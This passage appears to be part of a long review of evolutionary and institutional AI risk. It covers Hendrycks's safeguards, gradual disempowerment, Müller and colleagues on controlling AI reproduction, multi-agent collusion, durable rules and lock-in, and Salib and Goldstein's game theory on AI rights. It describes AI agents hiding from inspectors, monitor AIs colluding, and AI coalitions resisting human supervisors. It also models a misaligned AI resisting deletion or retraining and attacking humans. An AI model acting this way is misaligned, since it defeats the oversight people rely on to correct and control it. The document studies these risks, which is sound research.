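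His second remedy is to constrain what an AI can do. An "artificial conscience" is a separate module that blocks immoral actions an agent is considering. Other tools would inspect the AI's internals for hidden plans. But neural networks may be too complex for anyone to understand fully, and selection may favour self-deception. An AI that has to report its beliefs honestly can still get a dangerous plan past its supervisors if it sincerely believes the plan is safe.

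The third remedy is institutions for cooperation. Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AIs with different goals that would unite against any AI trying to dominate the rest. This works only if no single AI is stronger than all the others combined. The coalition might also turn on people. Developers could try to prevent that by making the AIs depend on human wellbeing, but he expects evolutionary pressure to overcome this safeguard eventually. He also wants governments to regulate AI as strictly as aviation, but he thinks AI rules need to come before disasters, whereas aviation rules usually followed fatal crashes.

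Since every remedy has flaws, he recommends using many at once. If three independent safeguards each miss 20% of harmful agents, together they miss only 0.8%. But that figure holds only for a single round. The agents that slip through are the ones that get copied, so each generation contains more agents that can pass all three, and developers would have to keep changing the safeguards.

Competition can also lead people to ignore safeguards they believe in. Hendrycks imagines wartime leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control if they give their AI weapons more autonomy, but expect certain defeat if they hold back while the enemy does not. They may well take the gamble. If both sides do and the risks are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one of them loses control. Safer weapons would lower this figure without removing the incentive to gamble, which an enforceable agreement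 could do.

### Losing influence without selfish AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that could arise even if every AI followed its instructions. In its account, institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. But economies, states and cultures have also depended on human work and thought, which gave them a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

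In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most people can buy coffee because they earn money from work, and farmers, drivers and baristas supply it because they need to earn money too. If AI does most of the work, people will no longer earn the wages that give companies a reason to care what they want.

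States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that live off oil revenue depend less on their citizens and have less need to listen to them. A government that lived off taxes on AI profits might behave the same way. If it also automated its police and army, it would no longer have to worry that officers might refuse to fire on a crowd.

The paper's account of culture relies most directly on selection. Harmful ideologies have always needed human hosts, and communities that ruined themselves lost out to others, which limited the damage. Ideas that AI systems write, choose and pass on would not face this limit. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Accounts of it by users and journalists ended up in the training data of later models, and with a few lines of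 prompting, models from other companies can now behave like Sydney. A trait therefore passed between lineages without anyone copying weights. The harm was small, and the episode is clearer evidence of inheritance than of selection, since nobody has shown that Sydney displaced anything.

Relying on a healthy institution to repair a failing one can leave people dependent on an institution they have less influence over. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would have solved an economic problem by trusting the government more just as their influence over it weakened.

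People could become richer throughout this process. Suppose they receive all the income in an economy that then grows tenfold, while their own income doubles. They now receive 20% of the total, and most of the economy serves somebody or something else. This has been called relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

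Hendrycks's argument is about which AIs survive, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* is largely about which companies, governments and ideas survive. Its argument applies even if the AIs involved are honest and obedient. Aligning each AI with its owner would not stop cautious organisations from losing to less cautious ones, and could speed this up, since owners will hand more decisions to systems they trust.

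*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption. The assumption matters because humans lose control of institutions only if machines can replace most people. If AI stalled after taking over half of all office work, governments would still need the taxes and cooperation of the workers it had not replaced. Selection among AI agents needs much less progress, since even simple programs can copy themselves and compete.

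### Controlling which systems reproduce

Müller and colleagues, writing in PNAS in April 2026, think that debates on AI safety have underestimated this possibility. They argue that AI could become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence. The rabies virus, for example, is extremely simple, yet it manipulates the mammals it infects. AI systems also use resources that people need, so one that copied itself efficiently would eventually take some of them.

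*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the paper, recommends above all that AI reproduction stay under central human control. This control has to be "absolute and complete", because anything less selects for AIs that can escape it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose there are a million unauthorised copies of an agent, and 1,000 of them can hide from inspectors. Each inspection deletes 99% of the rest, and the survivors have no time to multiply between inspections.

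| | Agents that can hide | Other agents | Share that can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| After one inspection | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| After two inspections | 1,000 | about 100 | 91% |

If each inspection deleted only half of the agents that can't hide, the hidden agents would need ten inspections to become the majority. Stricter control therefore selects more strongly for escape, as the paper warns. But two strict inspections also cut the population from a million to about 1,100, and if none of the copies had been able to hide, a third would have left about one. Imperfect control can succeed if it begins before any variant can hide, or if inspectors find a new way to detect the survivors before they multiply. The example supports acting early more than it supports waiting for perfect control, which may be impossible for software that fits on a private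 hard drive.

Müller and colleagues argue that we should not expect AI to become easier to control, as farm animals have over thousands of years of breeding. Farmers bred for traits that did not help the animals escape, whereas AI companies are selecting for intelligence, which makes a system better at deceiving people.

A trait can also spread without a whole system being copied. As Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains, bacteria can pick up resistance genes from quite different lineages. A language model might similarly work out which abilities it needs to survive, then find suitable code and add it to itself. Controls that cover only the copying of models would miss this. The paper discussed in the article predicts that breeder-like control would make a catastrophe less likely, although some risk of escape would remain.

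Boudry, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), shares Müller and colleagues' wish for more evolutionary thinking about AI but questions how close the danger is. They answer with the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage.

### Testing agents together

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, approach populations from the side of testing. They complain that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon have to deal with one another. They describe three ways in which groups of agents can fail:

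- Miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together. Two self-driving cars that both want to avoid a crash might swerve in the same direction.
- Conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Each may be perfectly aligned with its own user.
- Collusion, in which agents cooperate when people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

Collusion is a particular problem for alignment because many proposals for safer AI use one system to check another. These proposals fail if the two systems cooperate against the people relying on them. "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" lists selection pressures among seven factors that can lead to failure. Competition may favour bad dispositions or dangerous abilities, and agents may also learn bad dispositions from human data.

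They first ask researchers for better evaluation. They want tests of whether agents can cooperate, and of whether a group can manipulate people or override safeguards in ways that a single agent cannot. They also want open-ended simulations of selection and studies of how well these match real deployments. Those studies are essential because a simulated market might reward honesty that a real one punishes.

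The proposals also include technical protections, such as secure protocols for dealings between agents and ways for agents to reward one another's good behaviour. They include help from other fields too. Lawyers, for example, would need to decide who is liable when many systems cause harm together and no single one is to blame. Financial regulators already have experience supervising markets in which automated traders react to one another.

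### What gains and loses priority

None of these authors ranks every kind of safety work, but their recommendations imply changes to present priorities.

| Work | Priority | What it involves | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of populations | Gains | Running many different agents together and tracking which traits spread | Hammond and colleagues |
| Tests of evolvability | Gains | Checking whether a deployed system has what it needs to evolve | Rana and Singh |
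| Monitoring of human influence | Gains | Measuring how many decisions and resources people still control | Kulveit and colleagues |
| Agreements between developers and between states | Gains | Reducing the pressure to cut corners on safety | Hendrycks |
| Rules for agents | Gains | Controlling who may copy agents, what they may own and who pays for harm | HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Kulveit and colleagues, Hammond and colleagues |
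| Better training objectives | Stays | Making individual systems pursue the intended goals | Hendrycks |
| Tests for deception and tools for inspecting models | Stays | Finding the agents that regulators or developers should remove | Hendrycks |
| Testing models only in isolation | Loses | Approving a system without seeing how it behaves among others | Hammond and colleagues |
| The search for one complete solution to alignment | Loses | Expecting a single technique to make further safeguards unnecessary | Hendrycks |
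| Plans that consider only the leading laboratory's best system | Loses | Ignoring rival, modified and malicious agents | Hendrycks |

A population test could be fairly simple. Researchers might give 200 sales agents, built on several models, the same products to sell to simulated customers. After each round they would delete the agents with the lowest sales, replace them with slightly altered copies of the best ones, and count how many false claims the agents made. They would also need a comparison group in which they deleted and copied agents at random. If false claims became more common only when sales determined which agents survived, that would be good evidence that the market was selecting for dishonesty. The researchers could then change the rules, perhaps by fining agents for false claims, and see how large a fine it took to reverse the trend.

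Rana and Singh propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing checks, most of which cover only what a model can do. The new assessment would cover the whole system around the model, because a model that is harmless by itself could become evolvable once somebody gives it the means to copy and modify agents.

To monitor human influence, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track how much money AI systems spend without supervision and what fraction of major company decisions they make. In politics, they suggest using the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law. These figures could reveal a trend long before a crisis, but a government would also need to know when to act on them. Kulveit and colleagues leave the location of any tipping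 points as an open research question.

Rules and agreements that require human oversight, tax AI revenue or limit what AI may own all reduce profit, and the more profit companies lose, the more reason they have to evade them. A country that adopts the rules alone may also fall behind, as Bostrom warned about his own proposals. For these reasons, Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, though even supporters of deferral could value the extra time.

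### Where these authors disagree

The sharpest disagreement is over who should hold power. Müller and colleagues want complete human control over AI reproduction, and some central body would have to exercise it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who strengthen the state to fix one problem become more dependent on it, and a body that decided which AI systems could exist would be enormously powerful. Its staff might be just as exposed to lobbying and advice from AI as everyone else.

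Hendrycks would let a coalition of AIs help police other AIs. That is hard to reconcile with absolute human control, since a coalition strong enough to stop a dangerous AI might also be strong enough to resist its human supervisors. He does want people to keep the power to decide which AIs spread, so he opposes giving AIs rights for the next several decades. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that could represent people's interests at machine speed. This would bring more AI into politics to preserve human influence, and would work only if the delegates were aligned with the people they represented.

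They also differ on how much weight to give alignment. Hendrycks comes closest to putting it first. He lists support for AI safety research before his other two practical suggestions, delaying AI rights and securing international cooperation, though he values this research partly as a way to remove unsafe agents from a population. Müller and colleagues put control of reproduction above everything else. Hammond and colleagues describe the safety of a single system as the simpler problem, though still far from solved, and see an urgent need to work on groups of agents as well.

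Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. This seriously weakens the case for moving many researchers out of alignment. It is less of an objection to population tests or to measuring human influence, because both could begin without a complete plan and with fairly few resources.

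## Rules and institutions meant to last for centuries

Suppose a population test shows that a market rewards dishonest agents, and a government starts fining the companies that run them. The fines affect selection only while somebody collects them. A rule against a profitable trait has to keep working as long as the trait stays profitable, which could be as long as AI agents exist. Some researchers therefore study how institutions could last for centuries or longer, and a few argue that advanced AI would make this possible for the first time.

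A rule also has to cover nearly everyone, because those who escape it outgrow those who obey. If one of ten equal-sized companies secretly ignores a safety rule and so grows 2% a year faster than the others, its share of the market rises from 10% to about 23% in 50 years and 45% in a century. By then it may be powerful enough to get the rule repealed.

Even a short lapse in a rule can matter. If a rule held for 98 years of a century, the daily-changing variant from the earlier example could still spread to half the population during the two years it lapsed. If alignment erodes once control ends, agents might still behave badly after the rule is restored.

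### How long rules last

If a rule has the same chance p of failing each year, its chance of surviving 1,000 years is (1 − p)^1000. For that chance to be 50%, p has to be about 0.07%.

| Chance of failing each year | Time until half have failed | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 18 years | practically zero |
| 1% | 69 years | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.1% | about 690 years | 37% |
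| 0.07% | about 1,000 years | 50% |
| 0.01% | about 6,900 years | 90% |

The first row roughly matches the record of national constitutions. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, counted 792 constitutional systems in independent states between 1789 and 2006, of which 192 were still in force. They estimate that half of all constitutions fail by age 18 and that 19% survive to age 50. A failure rate of 3.8% a year is about 55 times too high for a 50% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

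A constitution's risk of failing varies with its age. Elkins and colleagues found that the risk peaks at around 10 and 35 years and that constitutions start to become secure only near 50. At a steady 3.8% a year, only about one in 9,000 would reach the present age of the US Constitution, so old constitutions are probably safer than young ones. Old ones still fail, though, and Sweden replaced its 165-year-old constitution in 1974. There is also no sign that people are getting better at writing constitutions, since the average lifespan was 21 years up to the First World War and has been 12 years since.

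The effect on selection depends on how long a given limit lasts, and a constitution's lifespan is only a rough guide to that. Countries often copy much of an old constitution into the new one, so a rule can outlast the document it came from. A limit can also end while the constitution stays in force, as when presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia amended their constitutions so that they could run again.

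Some organisations have lasted much longer. There was teaching at Oxford by 1096, and Iceland's parliament, the Althing, dates from 930, with a gap of over forty years after 1800. These examples suffer from survivorship bias, because we forget the institutions that did not last. If a million institutions each had a 1% chance of failing every year, about 43 would last 1,000 years by luck alone. Old organisations have also changed many of their rules, as Oxford did when it began giving women degrees in 1920.

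A better precedent comes from Törbel, a Swiss village that the political economist Elinor Ostrom discussed in *Governing the Commons* (1990). A 1517 regulation, still in force more than 450 years later, forbade villagers to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The rule directly limited competitors' growth, much as a limit on copying would for AI agents. But everyone in the village knew who owned which cows, and herds grew far more slowly than AI agents could be copied.

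### A pledge that lasted 29 months

AI companies have already had trouble keeping rules that might put them behind their rivals. Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and required stronger safeguards at each one. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to temporarily pause training more powerful models if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

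Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February without that pledge. In it, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over everyone else, though only for as long as it believes the lead is significant. The second is when all its leading competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

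Anthropic's main reason for giving up the pledge is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a selection argument applied to companies instead of agents. Anthropic adds that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge because of competition it expected, not because it was already losing a race.

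Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone, since meeting the highest security standard was "currently not possible" according to the RAND report that defined it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

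The change was smaller than it first appears. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protections. They argue that the main difference is the default. Anthropic used to plan for strong future safeguards unless its rivals' behaviour gave it a reason to relax them, and now it plans for weaker ones unless its rivals do more or it has a clear lead.

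They also mention that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force it into expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund think it is better to be honest about such constraints than to maintain a commitment nobody will follow. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse, and that the world has lost a useful signal, since a pause would have shown that Anthropic thought the danger was serious.

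Critics were harsher in the comments on Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One argued that a company that can change its commitment at any time has not committed to anything, and another said people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change drastically. He said his hopes for such policies had depended on governments turning them into regulation.

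Selection seems to have acted on the rules themselves. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, and Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already found manageable but dropped the pledge that could have burdened it most. This suggests that voluntary rules are likely to last only while they place little burden on the companies that adopt them. It is weak evidence about laws, because a state can punish companies that break them.

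### How AI could make rules last longer

Past institutions depended on people, who die, change their minds and misread their predecessors. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these weaknesses. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They think that, with enough investment, people could use it to build institutions that pursue almost any set of values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

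One definition of lock-in is an event that greatly narrows the range of likely long-run outcomes. The philosopher Will MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", the title of his 2025 paper for Forethought. He means effects that could easily have gone another way, last for a good part of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably change how good the future is. His term covers cases where rulers could change society but never want to.

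MacAskill describes how a dominant government could enforce a constitution indefinitely:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives this AGI power over the police and army, or builds police and military AI systems that obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in many places.
4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that later versions still have the same goals.

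Judges today have to guess what the drafters of an old constitution would have thought about new technology. A stored AI that had discussed thousands of cases with the drafters could answer new questions in much more detail.

Keeping several copies of the stored goals protects them from accidents. If three copies each have an independent 1% chance of giving a corrupted answer, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and with five copies this falls to about 0.001%. Finnveden and colleagues suggest also using majority votes to remove random drift in values, by asking many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds to judge the same question.

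But selection is not random. If officials keep replacing strict enforcers with slightly more lenient ones, every copy in use drifts the same way, so voting does not help. Reloading the original would reveal the change, but only if those in charge still want to know. The method also depends on aligning the first copy correctly, which nobody yet knows how to do. The backups would preserve any misunderstanding of the constitution in that copy.

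Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about aligning the systems and preventing drift than about storing information or defending a dominant institution. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but do not claim to have ruled out every source of drift. A very cautious institution could avoid difficult questions by halting progress in philosophy or technology, but it would be giving up an enormous amount to keep a rule.

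Loyal AI systems would not join a coup against an institution, but outsiders could still threaten it. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would only need enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution of similar strength, or leaving to settle space. Preventing others from leaving would close off the frontier where Hanson expected selection to be strongest. Once one coalition is far stronger than everyone else, they argue, a rival's values are unlikely to give it enough of an advantage to catch up.

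Longer lives could also help rulers stay in power, but perhaps not by much, since most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than aging. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged.

Permanent claims to star systems could also provide stability, if space favours the defender. MacAskill compares ways of dividing them up. "Finders keepers" favours whoever is most powerful when settlement begins, and an auction favours the richest. A more principled method could still be misguided. He thinks the division could come surprisingly soon after AI begins to improve very quickly, because sending small spacecraft to every reachable galaxy might take only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours. Secure borders would end selection by conquest, but agents inside each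 territory could still compete.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A government can take power without the means to rule forever and acquire them later. MacAskill imagines one that is very likely to survive for ten years and uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

A government can have a real chance of keeping power forever only if its risk of losing power falls fast enough from one stage to the next. Suppose the first stage lasts ten years, each later stage is twice as long as the one before, and the risk is 20% in every stage. The government then has about an 11% chance of surviving ten stages, which take 10,230 years. That is far higher than any constitution's chance of lasting so long, but it keeps falling towards zero as more stages pass. If the government instead halves the risk at each stage after the first, its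 chance of never losing power is about 65%.

Leaders might start this process for ordinary reasons. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to speed up technological change and shifts of power, so a person could live through far more upheaval in a single year. Rulers who only wanted to be safe for the rest of their lives might have to make their states much more stable, and making that stability last longer could then take little extra effort. MacAskill concludes that the point of no return could come well before the technology for permanent rule exists.

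These arguments are still speculative. Karnofsky had used lock-in to argue that this century could be unusually important, but in *Weak point in most important century lock-in* he listed it among the weakest parts of his case and called his own discussion "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* gives a much more detailed argument, but mostly addresses what is feasible rather than what is likely. MacAskill goes further and thinks events in our lifetimes are reasonably likely to have such lasting effects.

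### Design choices and their costs

Making a rule hard to amend in order to protect it often backfires. Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years if it is one standard deviation easier to amend than average, and a 13% chance if it is one standard deviation harder. Their explanation is that a leader who wants more than the constitution allows can either change it or discard it, and easy amendment makes changing it more attractive. The estimate comes from historical data, and countries with flexible constitutions may have been more stable for other reasons.

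If a rule is easy to amend, competitors can remove the restraint bit by bit. Lawmakers could make the central limits hard to change and the technical details easy to change, because details go out of date quickly. Germany's 1871 constitution, for example, devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons". No procedure can guarantee this, because a procedure can only determine who has to agree to a change. Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help oversee the company. Nobody outside Anthropic's governance can block a change.

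Separation of powers guards against capture by a single person or body. One agency could write the rules for AI agents, another could test them, and a court could settle disputes. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions last longer if a court can review whether laws and actions comply with them. They doubt that judges alone can stop a determined leader. In their account, a written constitution works mainly by making violations obvious, so many people can resist together, each expecting others to join.

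Automation threatens this protection, for the reasons Kulveit and colleagues give. A single fault could also affect all three agencies if they relied on the same AI model, so they would need models from different lineages. The drawbacks are slower decisions and the risk of deadlock. Disputes between presidents and legislatures have sometimes ended in new constitutions, as in France in 1958.

Review dates protect against rules that no longer fit. *Well Constituted Constitutions* (University of Illinois, 2007) recounts Thomas Jefferson's belief that the dead should not rule the living. He proposed that constitutions expire every 19 years. By coincidence, only half of constitutions last longer than that, according to Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Endurance of National Constitutions*.

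Regular expiry is dangerous for a rule that competitors want to escape, because they know when to lobby against it. A rule that expires every 20 years needs 50 renewals to last a millennium. If each renewal has a 95% chance of success, the rule has about an 8% chance of surviving all 50. For an even chance, each renewal would need about a 98.6% chance of success. A safer version would require a review every 20 years but keep the rule in force unless people voted to end it, though this makes outdated rules harder to remove.

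Independent verification guards against hidden drift, including drift in the people and systems that enforce the rule. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic still sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. Anthropic has since partly addressed this concern. Version 3.2 of its policy, from April 2026, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the company's choice of reviewers.

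Verification between states would be harder. MacAskill suggests that two countries could agree on a treaty enforced by AI, but each would have to check that the other's military and police systems had the treaty's goals. He thinks this would be possible in principle once researchers can read a neural network's goals from its weights. Inspectors would need access to closely guarded secrets. They could also come to favor the companies they inspect. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, lenient auditors will get more business.

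Nested rules assign each level of government the problems it can handle. Ostrom found that many lasting arrangements for shared resources worked this way. In Valencia, for example, farmers on each irrigation canal elect their own officials, who meet as a court to settle disputes over water. For AI, a company could track the agents it runs, a national regulator could inspect the company, and an international body could check that regulators were doing their jobs.

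Nesting guards against the failure or capture of any one level. Suppose two levels can each enforce a limit alone, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing in any year, with repairs finished by the next. Both would then fail in the same year 0.01% of the time, so the limit would have a 90% chance of holding for 1,000 years. But competition is likely to put pressure on every level at once, so the real chance would be lower. More levels also mean more paperwork and more disputes over who is in charge. Agents can move between servers far more easily than farmers can move between canals, so they may gather wherever enforcement is weakest.

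### The danger of rules that last

The main objection to durable institutions is that they can preserve mistakes and tyranny. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the government, police and army with copies. Such a regime would have no succession crisis and no disloyal officers. A later dictator might not need to spy on people, because the government could design new citizens to support it.

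MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend partly on new generations not fully sharing their parents' views. If parents or companies could choose the next generation's values, they might entrench today's moral errors, even with good intentions and without any dictator.

Finnveden and colleagues reply that an institution can be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It would then protect a way of making decisions and leave the decisions open. This is a good answer to the objection that all stability means stagnation, but selection can also act on the decision procedure. If AI agents could vote, for example, those that copied themselves fastest would soon have the most votes. The institution would therefore need lasting rules about who may vote and who may create voters, and those rules could be mistaken.

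They also argue that some stability may be necessary to stop others from locking in bad values. But every faction can say the same. MacAskill observes that a liberal government may fear that fascists will replace it, while a fascist government may fear liberal democracy. If each tries to entrench itself first, the competition is negative-sum, and the loser may never get another chance. Most factions would be better off with an agreement that nobody may entrench themselves, but that agreement would also have to last.

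A more modest reply is to limit permanent rules to a few things and prefer rules that keep options open, such as a ban on permanent claims to other star systems. If the ban turned out to be a mistake, people could lift it after 50 years and lose very little. But a short list of prohibitions leaves most competition untouched, including competition between agents in ordinary markets.

For those markets, making rules that last decades is more realistic than making rules that last millennia. A rule with an annual failure rate of about 1.4% has an even chance of lasting 50 years, and that rate is twenty times the one required for 1,000 years. Elkins and colleagues estimate that constitutions that are easy to amend already fail less often than that.

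## Legal personhood and property rights for AI agents

Contract and property law treat AI agents only as things to be owned, but several writers want to make the agents legal persons, which can hold rights and duties in their own names. A legal person need not be human or conscious. Companies are legal persons, which is why they can own buildings or sue suppliers.

Giving AI agents a place in the legal system would change which agents selection favors. Suppose an agent that cheats its customers earns 5% more than an honest one, and agents spend their earnings on copies of themselves, so cheating agents spread. If courts take back 10% of a cheating agent's earnings on average, it ends up with about 5% less than the honest agent, and honest agents spread instead, without anyone having to inspect the agents' values. But courts can only punish what they can prove, so the same rules also favor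 agents that are good at hiding their cheating.

The most detailed proposal is *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by a law professor and a philosopher (Salib and Goldstein, 2026). It would let advanced AIs make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrongfully harm them. Salib and Goldstein argue that these rights would make people safer, whether or not the AIs deserve them.

### Four entitlements and the agents they would favour

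A legislature could grant the parts of legal personhood separately, and they would favour different agents.

An agent with the right to contract could promise a customer a service and enforce payment. Agents that keep their word would do well because others would want to trade with them, but so would agents that write terms the other side misreads. The right to contract is nearly worthless without property rights, since an owner could take everything the agent earned.

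The right to own property would let an agent save, invest and rent its own servers. Agents that reinvested most of their earnings would end up with most of the wealth. This right affects selection more than any other, because a company could no longer end a lineage of agents by cutting off its money.

Legal personhood would let AI agents sue and be sued. The right to sue would protect agents from theft and sabotage, but an agent that could file a thousand lawsuits in an hour could also use it to wear down its rivals. The risk of being sued would favour careful agents, provided that agents have assets to lose. A careless agent could give its riskiest work to a copy with no money and let the copy go bankrupt, so lawmakers would probably have to require insurance or make copies share their debts.

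A right not to be deleted favours whichever agents already exist, including obsolete and badly behaved ones. It would not guarantee them descendants, since, as Salib and Goldstein point out, a company could keep a protected model but give nearly all its computers to a successor. If the right depended on whether an AI seemed able to suffer, selection would favour agents that convincingly appeared to suffer, whether or not they felt anything. Salib and Goldstein avoid this problem by looking only at how AIs respond to incentives.

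### A game between humans and AIs

Salib and Goldstein consider an AI that is partly misaligned and has "moderate power", meaning it might win or lose a conflict with humans. Its owner has good reason to replace it, because a system that shares 80% of the owner's goals is worth much more than one that shares 40%. The AI has good reason to resist, since it cannot pursue its goals after somebody deletes or retrains it.

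In their model, each side can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack includes shutting down or retraining the AI, and an AI attack is any attempt to disempower people permanently. Each cell lists the AIs' payoff first, then the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. Attacking is therefore better for the AIs whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

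The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order depends on the assumptions that a successful attacker gains the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of what both sides want, that attacking is better than defending, and that a two-sided war destroys the most.

A right not to be deleted might help where threats of punishment don't, since the AIs already expect humans to delete them. Suppose the right forces humans to treat obedient AIs a little better, so that the AIs get 1,500 for obeying and humans get 3,500 from their work. The AIs then prefer obeying to going to war, which would get them 1,000, and humans prefer using the AIs to leaving them alone, which would get humans 3,000.

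This peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have only 3,999 to divide. The AIs need more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, leaving humans less than 3,000, so no division satisfies both. The AIs also have reason to doubt that humans will keep honouring a right that requires them to give something up every year, especially if humans expect the AIs to grow stronger.

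Contracts work differently because trade makes both sides better off. The payoffs for a single trade between a buyer and a seller are these:

| | Without enforceable contracts | With enforceable contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the bargain | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one keeps it | 0 for the one who does, 5 for the cheat | 2 each |
| Neither keeps it | 1 each | 1 each |

Without a court, each party always does better by cheating, so nobody trades. If a court makes the cheater pay compensation and legal costs, the reward for cheating falls from 5 to 2, and keeping the bargain becomes the better choice.

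Humans and AIs could not simply sign a contract not to attack each other, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. They could sign contracts for small things, such as computing time in return for a vaccine. Each trade is worth only 3, but trades can repeat, while an attack ends the relationship. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, which is more than it could get by attacking. The game becomes:

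| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs trade | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Each side now does best to trade if the other trades, but still does best to attack if the other attacks. Peace is possible but not certain, and each side needs some reason to expect it from the other. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights before AIs become dangerous. Doing so would be more believable than a promise, because humans would be giving up profits they could have kept.

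### Where the game is weakest

The figure of 1,667 trades assumes that a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would in general only increase the number of trades required, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth 0.06% less than the one before, an endless series adds up to 3 / 0.0006 = 5,000, and with any larger discount trade never beats attacking. At one trade a day, that limit is a discount of about 20% a year. At one a week, it is only about 3%.

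The discount includes the risk that the other side will end the relationship, so mutual suspicion alone could make peace irrational. But the trades would probably become more valuable over time, which would strengthen the case for peace.

Both sides also have to be unsure when trade will end. If they knew which trade would be the last, each would want to attack before it, and then to attack even earlier so that the other couldn't attack first.

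That would be a danger if human work were about to lose its value. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could delay this for much longer than most people expect. They imagine a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Doing so would cost her $500 of legal work, so she pays an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. An AI with too few chips might likewise hire people to maintain its servers and save its computing power for something it valued more.

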